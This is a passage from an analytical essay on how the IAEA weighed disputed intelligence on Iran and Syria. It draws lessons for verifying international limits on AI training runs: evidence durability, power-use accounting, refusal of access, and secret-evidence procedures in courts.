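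Kelley, in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin*, set out the engineering case against the vessel in September 2015. Kelley had worked at American nuclear weapons laboratories and had been a director of the IAEA team that investigated Iraq. The intelligence described a cylinder 19 metres long and 4.6 metres in diameter, partly enclosed in reinforced concrete. Kelley put the steel at about 200 tonnes and the concrete at about 700. The steel figure is easy to check. A closed cylinder of that size has a surface of about 308 square metres, and Kelley expected walls 70 to 100 millimetres thick. At 85 millimetres, with steel at 7.85 tonnes per cubic metre:

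308 × 0.085 × 7.85 ≈ 205 tonnes

Few countries can make such a vessel, and Kelley found no sign that Iran or the factory named as its maker could. The dates also looked wrong to him because, according to the intelligence, Iran designed the vessel in 1999 and 2000 and installed it in 2000. In a 2010 book, the foreign explosives expert wrote about designing a chamber of this kind in those same years, without mentioning Iran or saying whether anyone had built it. Kelley suspected that the intelligence came from this book.

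Kelley also doubted the vessel's purpose as the Annex described it. The Annex linked the vessel to tests in which many detonation points set off a shell of explosive at once. Kelley argued that such tests use no uranium, so there would be nothing to contain. The Annex placed a test of the same kind at Marivan, about 500 kilometres away, without mentioning a chamber there.

The last part of the argument was that, to remove the chamber, Iran would have had to break up the concrete, cut up the steel and truck away about 900 tonnes, and nobody had reported satellite images of this. There was no chamber in the building when the Director General entered it on 20 September 2015.

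The agency's December assessment answered some of these points. New satellite images the agency had obtained from several sources supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had been at the site in the summer of 2000. The images are the best reply to Kelley's doubts about the dates, but an image cannot show how thick a cylinder's walls are or what it is for. The Director General had also seen recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and an incomplete ventilation system.

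Iran said that it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The agency rejected that account because its samples showed no trace of the compounds that long-term storage would have left, but this did not prove that the chamber had existed. The samples also contained two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to show any use of nuclear material.

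Kelley's point about removal is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that Iran would have acted while the site was under close satellite surveillance. According to the agency's information, the building was in use until late 2003, more than eight years before the agency asked to visit it in February 2012. The assessment does not answer Kelley's point about purpose, which remains a serious objection.

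Iran's behaviour after the request also counted against it. Satellite images showed workers covering the building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. The agency concluded that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there. Kelley guessed that Iran was testing the quality of the agency's intelligence. Rauf and Kelley had earlier given a better reason for refusing access, that confidential information about Iran kept leaking from the agency, but the leaks do not explain the demolition.

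Kelley thought it telling that the agency had declined Iranian offers of a visit to Marivan. The agency's later correction may explain the refusal. If "Marivan" was only the name of a test site somewhere else, visiting the Marivan region would have been pointless. But that would also mean the agency had misread a place name in supplied material and reported the mistake to its Board as fact.

Destroying evidence at a data centre would not require demolition work that satellites could detect. An AI agreement could make it a breach to delete logs once the body has asked for access. The council could then act on the deletion without deciding what the logs contained.

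### Missing seals and a letter with two versions

Gareth Porter, an American journalist, made the most detailed attack on the documents themselves in Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told Porter that the supposedly top-secret papers had no security markings and that letters from defence officials had no government seals. An anonymous senior IAEA official confirmed that the markings were missing but said this was "not a killer argument". The official said that the states that supplied the documents might have removed the markings, and that the agency did not know whether the originals had any.

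A supplier could have removed a marking to protect its source. But the agency could have asked whether this had happened, and Porter took the official's reply to mean that it had not asked. The agency also has not published any comparison with genuine Iranian military papers, like the one it made with Niger's correspondence.

Porter's strongest example was a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, a company that other documents linked to the green salt project. According to Common Dreams (2008), the letter concerned control systems for industrial machinery and had nothing to do with green salt. The incriminating part was the handwritten notes on the agency's copy, which mentioned people who appeared elsewhere in the alleged studies.

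In January 2008 Iran showed an IAEA team an original of the letter without any notes. Soltanieh said the team had accepted it as authentic. The agency reported in August 2009 that the original demonstrated a direct link between the documentation and Iran. This was correct, because someone had obtained a real letter from an Iranian company's files. But the link covered only the typed text, and the accusation depended on the notes, which could have been added to a genuine letter.

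The senior official offered Porter two explanations. Iran might have whited out the notes, or the sender might have kept a second original. The second is quite plausible, because notes made after the letter arrived would not be on the sender's copy. The agency could have tested this by finding out whose files Iran's original came from and asking the engineering firm how many originals it had signed. Porter found no sign that it had done so. A handwriting comparison might also have helped, but the United States refused to give Iran a copy because Iranian security officers could have used it to identify who wrote the notes. This reason makes sense only if the notes are genuine or the United States believed they were.

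Porter also challenged the claim that laboratories had vouched for the documents. The IAEA official remembered a Washington Post story in which two of three laboratories had found them credible. Dafna Linzer, who wrote the story, told Porter that it had not mentioned any such tests. It had described simulations at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in which none of the missile designs worked. This does not show forgery, since early engineering designs often fail, but the official had been relying on laboratory findings that the story did not report.

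### Who supplied the supplier?

In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Jenkins, who was British ambassador to the agency until 2006, repeats Porter's account of where the documents came from. A former German foreign ministry official told Porter that German intelligence obtained the material in 2004 from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group.

Nobody has confirmed this publicly. If it is true, the source had a motive to forge, but information from a hostile source can still be accurate. Jenkins also suspected that some governments were tempted in autumn 2007 to invent corroborating evidence, because the agency was close to settling its other questions with Iran and those governments would then have lost their means of pressure. Jenkins offered no evidence that any government did so and conceded that there was "no proof" of fabrication.

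### The case for believing the documents

Analysts who believed the allegations relied more on Iran's failure to explain them than on any single page of the documents. Chin and Lincy, of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, complained that Iran had answered many questions with bare denials or with explanations that other information contradicted. For example, Iran said it had developed its detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and gave the agency a list of five accidents. The agency found that these did not fit the dates and had nothing to do with the detonator programme. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator.

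Olli Heinonen headed the agency's safeguards department during the 2008 exchanges with Iran. In *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program* (2015), he considered the questions still outstanding and thought the assessment was highly unlikely to be the last word. Inspectors got new material after Israel seized a nuclear archive in Tehran in 2018.

Some supporters overstated the agency's conclusions. FDD's *Deciphering the IAEA Report on Iran's PMD* (2015) quotes a former American official's phrase "a full-scale Manhattan Project", although the agency had described feasibility and scientific studies. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, understated the agency's conclusions when he said that the assessment showed no sign of a military nuclear programme.

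The State Department called the IAEA's assessment consistent with what American intelligence had said in 2007, according to Space War's *Iran did work relevant to nuclear bomb says UN watchdog*. This agreement is weak confirmation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *IAEA Report Reveals Iran Obeys Letter of Deal, Not Spirit* judged that the agency's conclusions on work after 2003 came almost entirely from member states' intelligence. If the United States supplied much of that intelligence, the IAEA's assessment partly repeated the American one.

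### Which tests the documents passed

| Test | What is publicly known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The agency asked about the underlying sources; the only published account is Porter's | Unsettled |
| Forensics | The agency asked about the supplier's tests and has published none of its own | Unsettled |
| Form | No security markings, and no seals according to Iran; the agency has published no explanation | Doubtful |
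| Technical content | The missile reports are consistent; the green salt process is flawed, as the missile designs reportedly are | Passed for consistency only |
| Hidden facts | The workshops matched, and the typed letter was real | Passed, but not for the incriminating details |
| Independence | Interviews and images support parts of the wider case; the number of separate sources is disputed | Partly passed |

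The results make it unlikely that the whole collection was invented. A forger would have needed a real letter from a company's files, a good knowledge of three workshops, and the ability to write hundreds of pages of engineering that skilled readers found coherent. Iran's confirmation of much of the information on organisations is further evidence against a complete invention.

The public record doesn't rule out that a forger added material to genuine documents. Iran or the inspectors confirmed mostly names, places and organisations, which a forger with access to the real files could have left unchanged. The tests that could expose additions are tracing the documents' origin and examining them forensically, and the agency put its questions about both to the state that supplied the documents.

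This uncertainty had limited legal consequences for Iran, because the Board closed its review of the documents in December 2015 without making a new finding. But Jenkins says the 2011 assessment persuaded European governments to adopt harsh sanctions. A published assessment can therefore do much of the damage of a finding, even if no council has voted on it.

### The missing procedure, and what the agency promised

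In a 2015 study excerpted on Arms Control Law, Rauf and Kelley blamed much of this on the agency's structure. They said the agency had no transparent process for receiving and authenticating intelligence, and no established way to share it with the accused state or the Board. They proposed that accusers argue their case openly before the Board. They also warned that inspections could become a "feedback loop", in which a government learns from the agency's visits which of its own reports are accurate.

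Their earlier article had argued that the agency also lacked the right people, because its inspectors were mostly experts in accounting for nuclear material. In Iraq in the 1990s, outside specialists had done all the weapons analysis. The article proposed such a team for Iran, and independent reviewers for disputed conclusions. Iran had made it harder to assemble one by refusing inspectors from the United States, Britain and France. An AI body would have a similar problem, because many of the people who can judge a large training run work for companies in the states most likely to accuse one another.

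The IAEA had described its rules a year before the final assessment, in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The document answered members' questions about the "State-level concept", under which the agency considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole, not just site by site. Some members worried that this approach would give foreign intelligence more influence.

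The agency said that information from third parties, meaning other states, organisations or individuals, was a very small part of what it used. It promised to analyse all information thoroughly before acting on it, to approach the state concerned as the first step in any follow-up, and to keep the Board informed about its use of third-party information. For each state, a group of agency staff compares all the information about it, and several levels of management review the group's reports. The agency said it had found some third-party information "lacking in credibility" and some accurate, but gave no numbers or examples.

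These promises are useful, particularly the one to ask the accused state first. But the validation the agency described is mainly a check by technical staff that information is internally consistent, followed by a comparison with everything else known about the country. Curveball's fabricated story also struck experts as technically sound. The paper's section on information does not require a supplier to provide originals, explain provenance or disclose its own analysts' doubts, and it does not commit the agency to forensic tests.

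Russia's representative on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, raised a similar objection at an agency symposium that October. Jenkins quotes him complaining that the paper contained no proper mechanism to guarantee that information was authentic, and that members were expected simply to trust the secretariat's choice.

An AI body could answer part of this objection without exposing any source. It could publish its list of tests before it receives any intelligence, then report to its council which tests each important document had passed, failed or not undergone. The Board would have learned from such a report in 2011 whether anyone other than the supplier had examined the alleged studies files, and whether the IAEA had asked about the missing seals.

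## Confirming a lead with the body's own inspectors

The "alleged studies" documents mostly described engineering work, which left little for inspectors to find a decade later. The IAEA's next investigation of Iran also began with stolen papers, but some of these led inspectors to places where Iran had handled uranium, which is very hard to clean up.

If inspectors find undeclared uranium in such a place, the Board can act on their samples, and nobody has to prove or reveal the papers that provided the lead. Laboratories in several countries can measure the same sample, so delegates don't have to trust the accuser's scientists either.

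To confirm a lead, inspectors need a right to enter places the host state has not declared. The trace has to survive until they get in, even if the host tries to remove it. The body also needs time, because negotiating access, analysing samples and questioning the host can take years.

The standard IAEA agreement allows a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. According to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), the agency had invoked this power only twice, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agreement sets no deadline, so a state can delay indefinitely. An optional supplement, the Additional Protocol, gives quicker access, usually at 24 hours' notice. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from January 2016 to February 2021, and all the inspections that produced the uranium samples took place in that period.

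### The archive and the four sites

On the night of 31 January 2018, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a Tehran warehouse, cut open its safes and took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs holding another 55,000 files on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Israeli officials estimated that this was 20 to 50 per cent of the archive, according to FDD, a think tank that favours pressure on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* reports that Israel shared the material with the IAEA, which drew up questions about four places.

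The raid also warned Iran. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly about a second warehouse, in Tehran's Turquzabad district, and said Iran had begun emptying it after losing the archive. Inspectors sampled the site in February 2019. By then Iran had removed some of the shipping containers, and satellite images had shown workers scraping the ground. Fortune (2025) reports that Iran at first blocked access to two other sites. Inspectors sampled them in August 2020, two months after the Board called on Iran to cooperate.

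Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and laboratories analyse single particles from them. A particle can have the same mix of isotopes as uranium in the ground but a chemical form that shows somebody processed it. The IAEA calls this natural uranium "of anthropogenic origin". It found such particles at Turquzabad, along with depleted uranium and enriched uranium containing U-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. The table draws on the IAEA's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, and on *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), which analyses the fuller report that followed.

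| Site | What happened to it | What the samples showed | What the agency also asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Razed in 2003 and 2004 | No useful samples | Workers drilled a uranium metal disc to make neutron sources for a bomb |
| Varamin | Most buildings demolished in 2004 | Processed uranium that fits conversion work | A pilot plant ran from 1999 to 2003, and 13 containers of equipment left it |
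| "Marivan" | Structures demolished between 2019 and 2021 | Depleted uranium | Four explosive tests used full-scale implosion systems |
| Turquzabad | Containers removed and ground scraped in 2018 | Natural, enriched and depleted uranium | Some of the containers had come from Varamin |

The uranium at Varamin had survived demolition and the passage of 16 years. At Lavisan-Shian, however, Iran had hauled away the rubble and refused to let the agency examine it, so the method can fail if a site is cleared thoroughly enough.

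Samples alone cannot establish the claims in the last column. A particle can show that somebody converted uranium at Varamin, but not how many containers left or which ones Iran considered essential. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agency dated tests of the neutron sources to 15 February and 3 July 2003. Documents are the most likely source of such details, although the agency said only that it had used all the relevant information available to it.

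Some of the evidence depended little on Israeli intelligence. In March 2022 the agency checked 302.7 kg of uranium that Iran had sent from a Tehran laboratory to a conversion plant, and the amount did not match Iran's declaration. In May 2024 the agency told Iran that some uranium from metal-making experiments in 1995 to 2000 was missing, and that measurement errors could not explain the gap. Iran rejected the result.

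### What the Board found in June 2025

The full report, dated 31 May 2025, concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also found "no credible indications" that such a programme was still running, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* noted. Twelve days later the Board passed a text from the United States, Britain, France and Germany by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

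The resolution has the same title as the February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and does not mention Israel or the archive. Its central paragraph finds Iran in noncompliance because it had failed since 2019 to give "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities. The agency had learned from the archive where to look, and the particles gave it a fair reason to demand an explanation. The breach was Iran's failure to provide one, so a delegate who thought the archive was forged could still vote for that paragraph.

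The preamble depends more on the archive. It notes the agency's conclusion about a structured programme and lists Lavisan-Shian among three places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material, although inspectors had no samples from there. A delegate who voted for the resolution also lent some support to these claims.

### Iran's objection

Iran had replied to the report on 3 June in a letter that the agency circulated as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran complained that the main assessments were "entirely derived" from Israeli documents and claims, and called Israel an enemy that had sabotaged Iranian sites and assassinated Iranian scientists. Iran also argued that the Board had closed these matters in 2015, when it ended its review of the alleged studies.

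The objection is strongest for Marivan. In 2023 Iran offered an explanation for the depleted uranium there, that another state had operated a mine and a laboratory on the site. The agency accepted this as possible and stopped pursuing the matter, but did not change its view that Iran had carried out explosive tests. That view now rests on other evidence, which according to Iran consisted of photographs of doubtful authenticity. The Board left Marivan off its list of places with undeclared material. (Iran's letter places the bunker there at Abadeh, far from the Marivan region, which fits the agency's 2015 correction that "Marivan" was only a site's name.)

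Iran has to explain the uranium particles found at Varamin and Turquzabad as well as challenge the documents. It says Varamin was used to extract sodium sulphate, but the agency found no trace of that chemical. In June 2023 Iran said it had exhausted its efforts to discover where the particles came from, but by May 2025 it was blaming sabotage.

Sabotage was possible, since Mossad had been inside a warehouse about five kilometres from Turquzabad, but it would have been difficult. A saboteur would have had to plant several kinds of uranium at one site and a different mixture at another. According to Iran's letter, the agency also said that particles at Turquzabad matched some from the Tehran laboratory, where Iran itself had worked with uranium. Iran had not published evidence of sabotage.

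An inspection therefore confirms a lead independently only if the state that supplied the lead could not have planted what the inspectors find. Planted evidence is a greater risk with AI than with uranium, because an intelligence service that can copy training logs from a server can often write files to it as well. An AI inspection body should prefer evidence that an intruder cannot create remotely, such as chips in racks or a meter reading at the power company.

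The IAEA may also have failed to keep its own information secret. Albright and colleagues say the May report described conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. A state that sees those questions in advance can work out the lead that prompted them.

### The reactor in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir el-Zour in eastern Syria. The United States gave the IAEA its intelligence on the site in April 2008, including photographs that it said showed a reactor under construction inside. If the agency had known in August 2007, it could have asked to see the building while it was still standing. By the time its inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new structure.

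They took samples anyway and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the site had held an ordinary military building and that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria then refused further visits to the site and access to three related locations. In May 2011 the agency reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor (The National, *IAEA and Syria hail progress on resolving Assad's nuclear secrets*, 2026). On 9 June the Board found Syria in noncompliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions.

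This finding went further than the one on Iran. The Board declared that Syria had built an undeclared reactor, but the particles its inspectors collected showed only that uranium had been there. The rest of the case relied on satellite images and American intelligence. The intelligence was therefore part of the evidence for the finding, which gave a sceptical delegate reason to hesitate. A finding that Syria had obstructed the investigation would have been easier to defend on the inspectors' evidence alone.

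The reactor finding was nevertheless correct. In 2024 inspectors sampled the three related locations and found many uranium particles at one, some of a kind produced by turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Association, 2025). Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, and its successor agreed to open the sites. On 17 July 2026 the new government told the agency about another site, where inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes of the metal was in fuel rods, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026).

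On 29 August inspectors returned to the bombed site, where excavation had uncovered cooling equipment. The agency confirmed that the equipment was consistent with a reactor, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). The Board then resolved that Syria was no longer in noncompliance, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026).

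The evidence had been in the ground for 19 years. Inspectors lacked access to it, and they got that only because the government changed.

### What could replace the uranium particle

A training run leaves behind equipment, records and people's memories, but it doesn't contaminate the building. The most informative of these traces are the easiest to destroy. The lifetimes in the table are rough estimates.

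| Trace | What it could show | How long it lasts if the host wants it gone |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of chip memory | What is running now | Seconds after the power goes off |
| Training logs and model files | The size and date of the run | Minutes to hours |
| Power and cooling records on site | When the chips were busy | Minutes to hours |
| Network equipment | That the chips could work on one run | Days to weeks |
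| Chips | The site's capacity | Weeks |
| Records outside the site, such as power bills and satellite images | When the site was busy | Years, if the host cannot reach them |
| Staff memories | What ran and who ordered it | Years, though details fade within months |

Network equipment can help inspectors tell what a hall of chips was built for. Chips can answer users' requests in small groups, but a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Fast switches and optical cables connecting a whole hall therefore suggest that it was built for training. They do not show that a forbidden run took place, because a company might install them for permitted runs.

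Model files could show much more, but they are small. A model the size of LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, takes up 3.2 terabytes, which fits on one drive. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second, sending it elsewhere would take:

3.2×10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ = 256 seconds

If the drive is encrypted, the host can make the remaining data unreadable by deleting the key. The Additional Protocol's 24 hours' notice would be far too long for such evidence, and even inspectors waiting at the gate might be too late.

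The state has a reason to keep the model, since it cheated to obtain it. But the model may be in another city, where inspectors with a right to enter only one data centre would not find it.

Interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say that staff could reveal a violation through inconsistencies in their accounts. How well this works depends on how well accomplices can lie. The archive stolen from Iran reportedly included "deception folders" that recorded what officials had told the IAEA, so that their answers would match at the next meeting.

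AI inspectors could interview engineers separately and ask about details they are unlikely to have rehearsed, such as which week the cooling failed or who was on call that night. The inspectors would need to keep the questions secret until the interview, and the engineers would need to believe that their government would not punish them for their answers.

### Making traces before there is a dispute

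Because the best traces disappear so quickly, an AI agreement would have to create durable ones in advance. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that record a data centre's power use, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Inspectors could then check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the site must have done. This resembles the IAEA's uranium accounting, in which inspectors add up what a state declared and look for discrepancies.

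Suppose a 100 MW site full of GB300 chips runs at full power for 90 days. It uses 216,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough for 6.6×10²⁶ operations by the earlier estimate. If the declared jobs explain only 150,000 MWh, the rest could have paid for:

66,000 ÷ 216,000 × 6.6×10²⁶ ≈ 2×10²⁶ operations

The gap is 200 times a limit of 10²⁴, which would be a serious matter, though the host might still show that the chips had been serving users or running inefficient code. It is only a fifth of a limit of 10²⁷, so under that limit it would not by itself prove anything about this site.

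Measurement error limits the method too. If inspectors can reconcile the power total only to within 5 per cent, the error alone could hide 3.3×10²⁵ operations, or 33 forbidden runs of 10²⁴. The IAEA had the same problem in Iran. It judged in 2015 that any nuclear material available to the weapons programme would have fallen within the uncertainties of its accounting. This kind of accounting works much better for a high limit than a low one.

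It also covers only sites that have sensors, and many of the devices do not exist yet. At a hidden data centre, inspectors would have to rely on the equipment, the staff, or records held by others. A power company's bills are useful if the company is independent of the state, but often it is not. Commercial satellite archives are safer, and at Turquzabad they let the agency trace the movement of containers back to 2010. In an AI case, these archives would mostly help inspectors test the host's explanation.

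### When access is refused

Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's vote in June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. By February 2026 the agency was relying on satellite images for signs of activity at the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images showed regular traffic at the entrance, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA Report Says Iran Must Allow Inspections, Points at Isfahan* (2026), but could not show what the vehicles carried.

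In June 2026 the Board passed another resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its noncompliance and noted that the agency had been unable to verify declared uranium for a year. It could establish Iran's refusal to cooperate beyond dispute, but it still did not know where the uranium was.

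Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, and that others could also presume the refusing state is hiding a real violation. Treating refusal as a breach is sound, as the 1993 finding against North Korea showed. The presumption is riskier, since a state may have honest reasons to refuse. It becomes more reasonable if the state has also turned down limited access that would protect its secrets.

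A breach of procedure would justify penalties but would not show the council whether a forbidden model exists. Syria's new government settled a similar question after 15 years by opening its sites, where the fuel rods remained. A secretly trained model would be long out of date by then, and its files might have been deleted at the outset.

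## What the accused state is shown and how it answers

When a state keeps inspectors out, or deletes its logs before they arrive, the council may have little evidence except intelligence that the accused state has never seen. The accused state has good reason to ask to see it, because it cannot show that a document is forged or offer an innocent explanation without knowing what the document says. The supplying state has equally good reason to refuse, since the document may expose an informant or a tapped line. The council does not yet know whether the accused state is innocent and would use the document to clear itself, or guilty and would use it to find the leak.

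### Iran's complaint

Under the work plan of August 2007, Iran was to receive all the alleged-studies documents, review them and give the IAEA its assessment. In September 2008 Iran complained that it had never received the documents. In its note, which the IAEA circulated in Russian as *Сообщение от 28 сентября 2008 года* (2008), Iran said it had seen slides but received no originals. It asked how anyone could accuse a country without producing originals and then expect it to prove its innocence.

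The best argument in the note was that the agency had itself questioned the form of Iran's papers. The agency had reported that Iran's reply dwelt on flaws of form and format. But Iran said that in August 2008 agency staff had asked why a copy of the first page of its papers on green salt was folded and why the fonts differed, and had requested the originals. By the same standard, both the examiners and the accused state need originals to test the accuser's papers.

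The agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, partly agreed. In June 2008 he told the Board that much of the material had reached the agency only in electronic form, and that it would clearly help if the suppliers released whatever would not spread weapons knowledge, including papers that supposedly linked the three parts of the alleged studies. More than a year later, in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei (2009) was still asking the suppliers to let the agency share as much as possible.

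Both speeches also blamed Iran for withholding access and explanations, and Iran's complaint is weaker here. Iran needed the originals to prove a forgery, but it didn't need them to explain what a workshop had been making in 2003 or to let inspectors interview an engineer. Similarly, a data centre's operator could produce its records for June without reading the intercept that prompted the request.

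The suppliers' refusal gave Iran an argument it could use for years. In 2020 Iran said that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services did not entitle the agency to ask for access. In a June 2024 note carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran again objected that the agency had no authentic documents to support its claims about undeclared locations. By then the agency also had its own uranium samples from some of those places.

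### Russia's demand

Russia wanted a general rule for the IAEA's use of information from outside its own inspections. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, given at the IAEA's 2014 symposium, Berdennikov (2014) said that if the secretariat used such information, it should "duly disclose its origin" and defend the information's credibility in an open discussion at the Board. He also said that every state should be able to defend itself in public against false allegations, and that the secretariat should ignore outside information that did not arrive officially and openly, even when it was only planning inspections.

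A document's origin can mean the government that supplied it or how that government got it. Naming the government often does little harm. Iran said in its 2008 note that the United States had supplied every document on a list the agency showed Iran that April, except three pages of diagrams. Revealing how the United States got the documents could have endangered someone.

The proposed limit on planning would do more damage, because it would end confidential tips. The IAEA's members had argued about using such information since 1991, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Maslov and Ustinov (2020), in *IAEA Verification Activities*, recount that Hans Blix, then Director General, warned that an agency limited to what Baghdad's officials provided would have been a "paper tiger". Blix proposed that two specialists reporting directly to him sift the information governments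 supplied. Western countries agreed, but the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, feared that the agency would come to work from intelligence services' information, as they thought Interpol did. In February 1992 the Board confirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information but did not decide whether to call on members to supply theirs.

Maslov and Ustinov, diplomats at Russia's mission in Vienna who were giving their personal views, ask for a little less than Berdennikov did. They would let the secretariat use outside information if it were ready to defend that information openly before member states. They add that Western governments call this demand "micromanagement". They also say that such information was the basis for almost all of the Board's findings of noncompliance. This is an exaggeration, because the agency's own samples had contradicted North Korea's declaration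 before the 1993 finding, and Libya had admitted its programme before the 2004 finding.

Hibbs suggested that Moscow feared bad information would give the United States cover to interfere in countries friendly to Russia. But he also wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2014 that Russia's questions were good ones, which the agency had to answer to governments' satisfaction. The Western objection is convincing for inspections, because a debate about where to send inspectors would warn the state they were about to visit. It is much less convincing for a finding, because by then the inspectors have already visited or the state has refused them.

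### Criminal courts

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried war crimes of the 1990s, needed information from governments that had watched the fighting. Its Rule 70 let governments supply leads that could not be disclosed without their consent. If a government agreed to let its information be used in court, the accused had to see it first. The judges could not then order the government to produce more, or make a witness answer questions about the information if the witness refused on grounds of confidentiality. But they could exclude the evidence if it made the trial unfair.

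Under the rule, Wesley Clark, who had commanded NATO's forces in the 1999 Kosovo war, testified in December 2003 against Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Serbia. The judges closed the courtroom to the public but let American government lawyers attend, and the United States could ask for cuts before the tribunal released the transcript. The judges largely limited Milošević's questions to the subjects Clark had testified about. Milošević died in 2006, before the tribunal reached a verdict, so the judges never ruled on how much weight to give such testimony.

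The International Criminal Court has a similar rule in Article 54(3)(e) of its statute, and in 2008 it nearly ended the court's first trial, that of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader charged with using child soldiers. The court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) describes how prosecutors had collected documents in confidence on a large scale, mostly from the United Nations. Under their arrangement, every document from the peacekeeping mission was confidential unless a UN official said otherwise. More than 200 of the documents might have helped the defence, but prosecutors could not show them to Lubanga's lawyers or, in most cases, to the judges.

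The trial judges halted the case on 13 June 2008. In October the appeal judges upheld the halt and laid down steps for such material:

1. The judges see the documents, with only the prosecutor present.
2. They decide whether the defence would normally have a right to them.
3. If so, the prosecutor asks the provider to consent.
4. If the provider refuses, the judges may not overrule it. They must decide whether other measures can still make the trial fair.

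The prosecutor might, for example, formally admit the fact that a hidden document would have proved. If no measure is enough, the trial cannot continue.

In September the trial judges refused to resume until they could see every document without redactions, according to the International Law Observer's *Trial Chamber maintains stay of proceedings in Lubanga Case*. The halt changed the providers' minds, and by mid-October they had agreed to give the judges complete access. After reading the documents, the judges were no longer concerned that the defence could have used them, according to JURIST's *ICC to resume Lubanga trial after agreement to release evidence* (2008). The International Criminal Court then set a trial date in January 2009, according to its *Stay of proceedings in the Lubanga case is lifted*. In 2012 it convicted Lubanga and sentenced him to 14 years.

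Unlike the Lubanga prosecutors, an AI body should not accept intelligence under a blanket promise of secrecy. The case also shows that a supplier that wants a result may agree to disclose more once it learns that secrecy will prevent that result. A government would have more at stake in a finding against its main rival in AI than the UN had in Lubanga's conviction.

### Special advocates

Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases that involved national security. A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who represents the interests of someone the court has excluded from part of the hearing. The advocate sees the secret evidence, can argue that the government should disclose more of it, and can question the government's witnesses in the closed session. But after reading the secret material, the advocate may not discuss the case with the client without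 the court's permission.

The main weakness of the system is that advocates cannot ask their clients about the secret evidence. Suppose the evidence says that a client met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 May. The client may have been in hospital that day but does not know that the date matters. The advocate can therefore find contradictions within the evidence but often cannot find outside facts that would disprove it.

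The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the use of secret evidence in *A and Others v United Kingdom* in February 2009. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain had detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, partly on secret evidence. The court accepted that a government could withhold evidence from detainees if special advocates saw it, but each detainee had to know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. A hearing was unfair if the open evidence contained only general assertions and the decision rested solely or to a decisive degree on the secret evidence.

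The court applied this test to nine men. Five lost on this point because the government had told them about particular meetings, documents or purchases that they could have disputed. The other four won. The government had accused some of them of raising money for terrorists, for example, but withheld the evidence that connected the money to terrorism.

In June 2009 Britain's highest court applied the same rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. The government then revoked the orders against two men rather than disclose more of the secret evidence against them.

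### Sanctions, and a dispute between states

In July 2013, the EU's highest court gave its second judgment on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN had listed him in 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets because of the listing. The EU had a summary of the UN committee's reasons but none of the evidence behind them, which others held.

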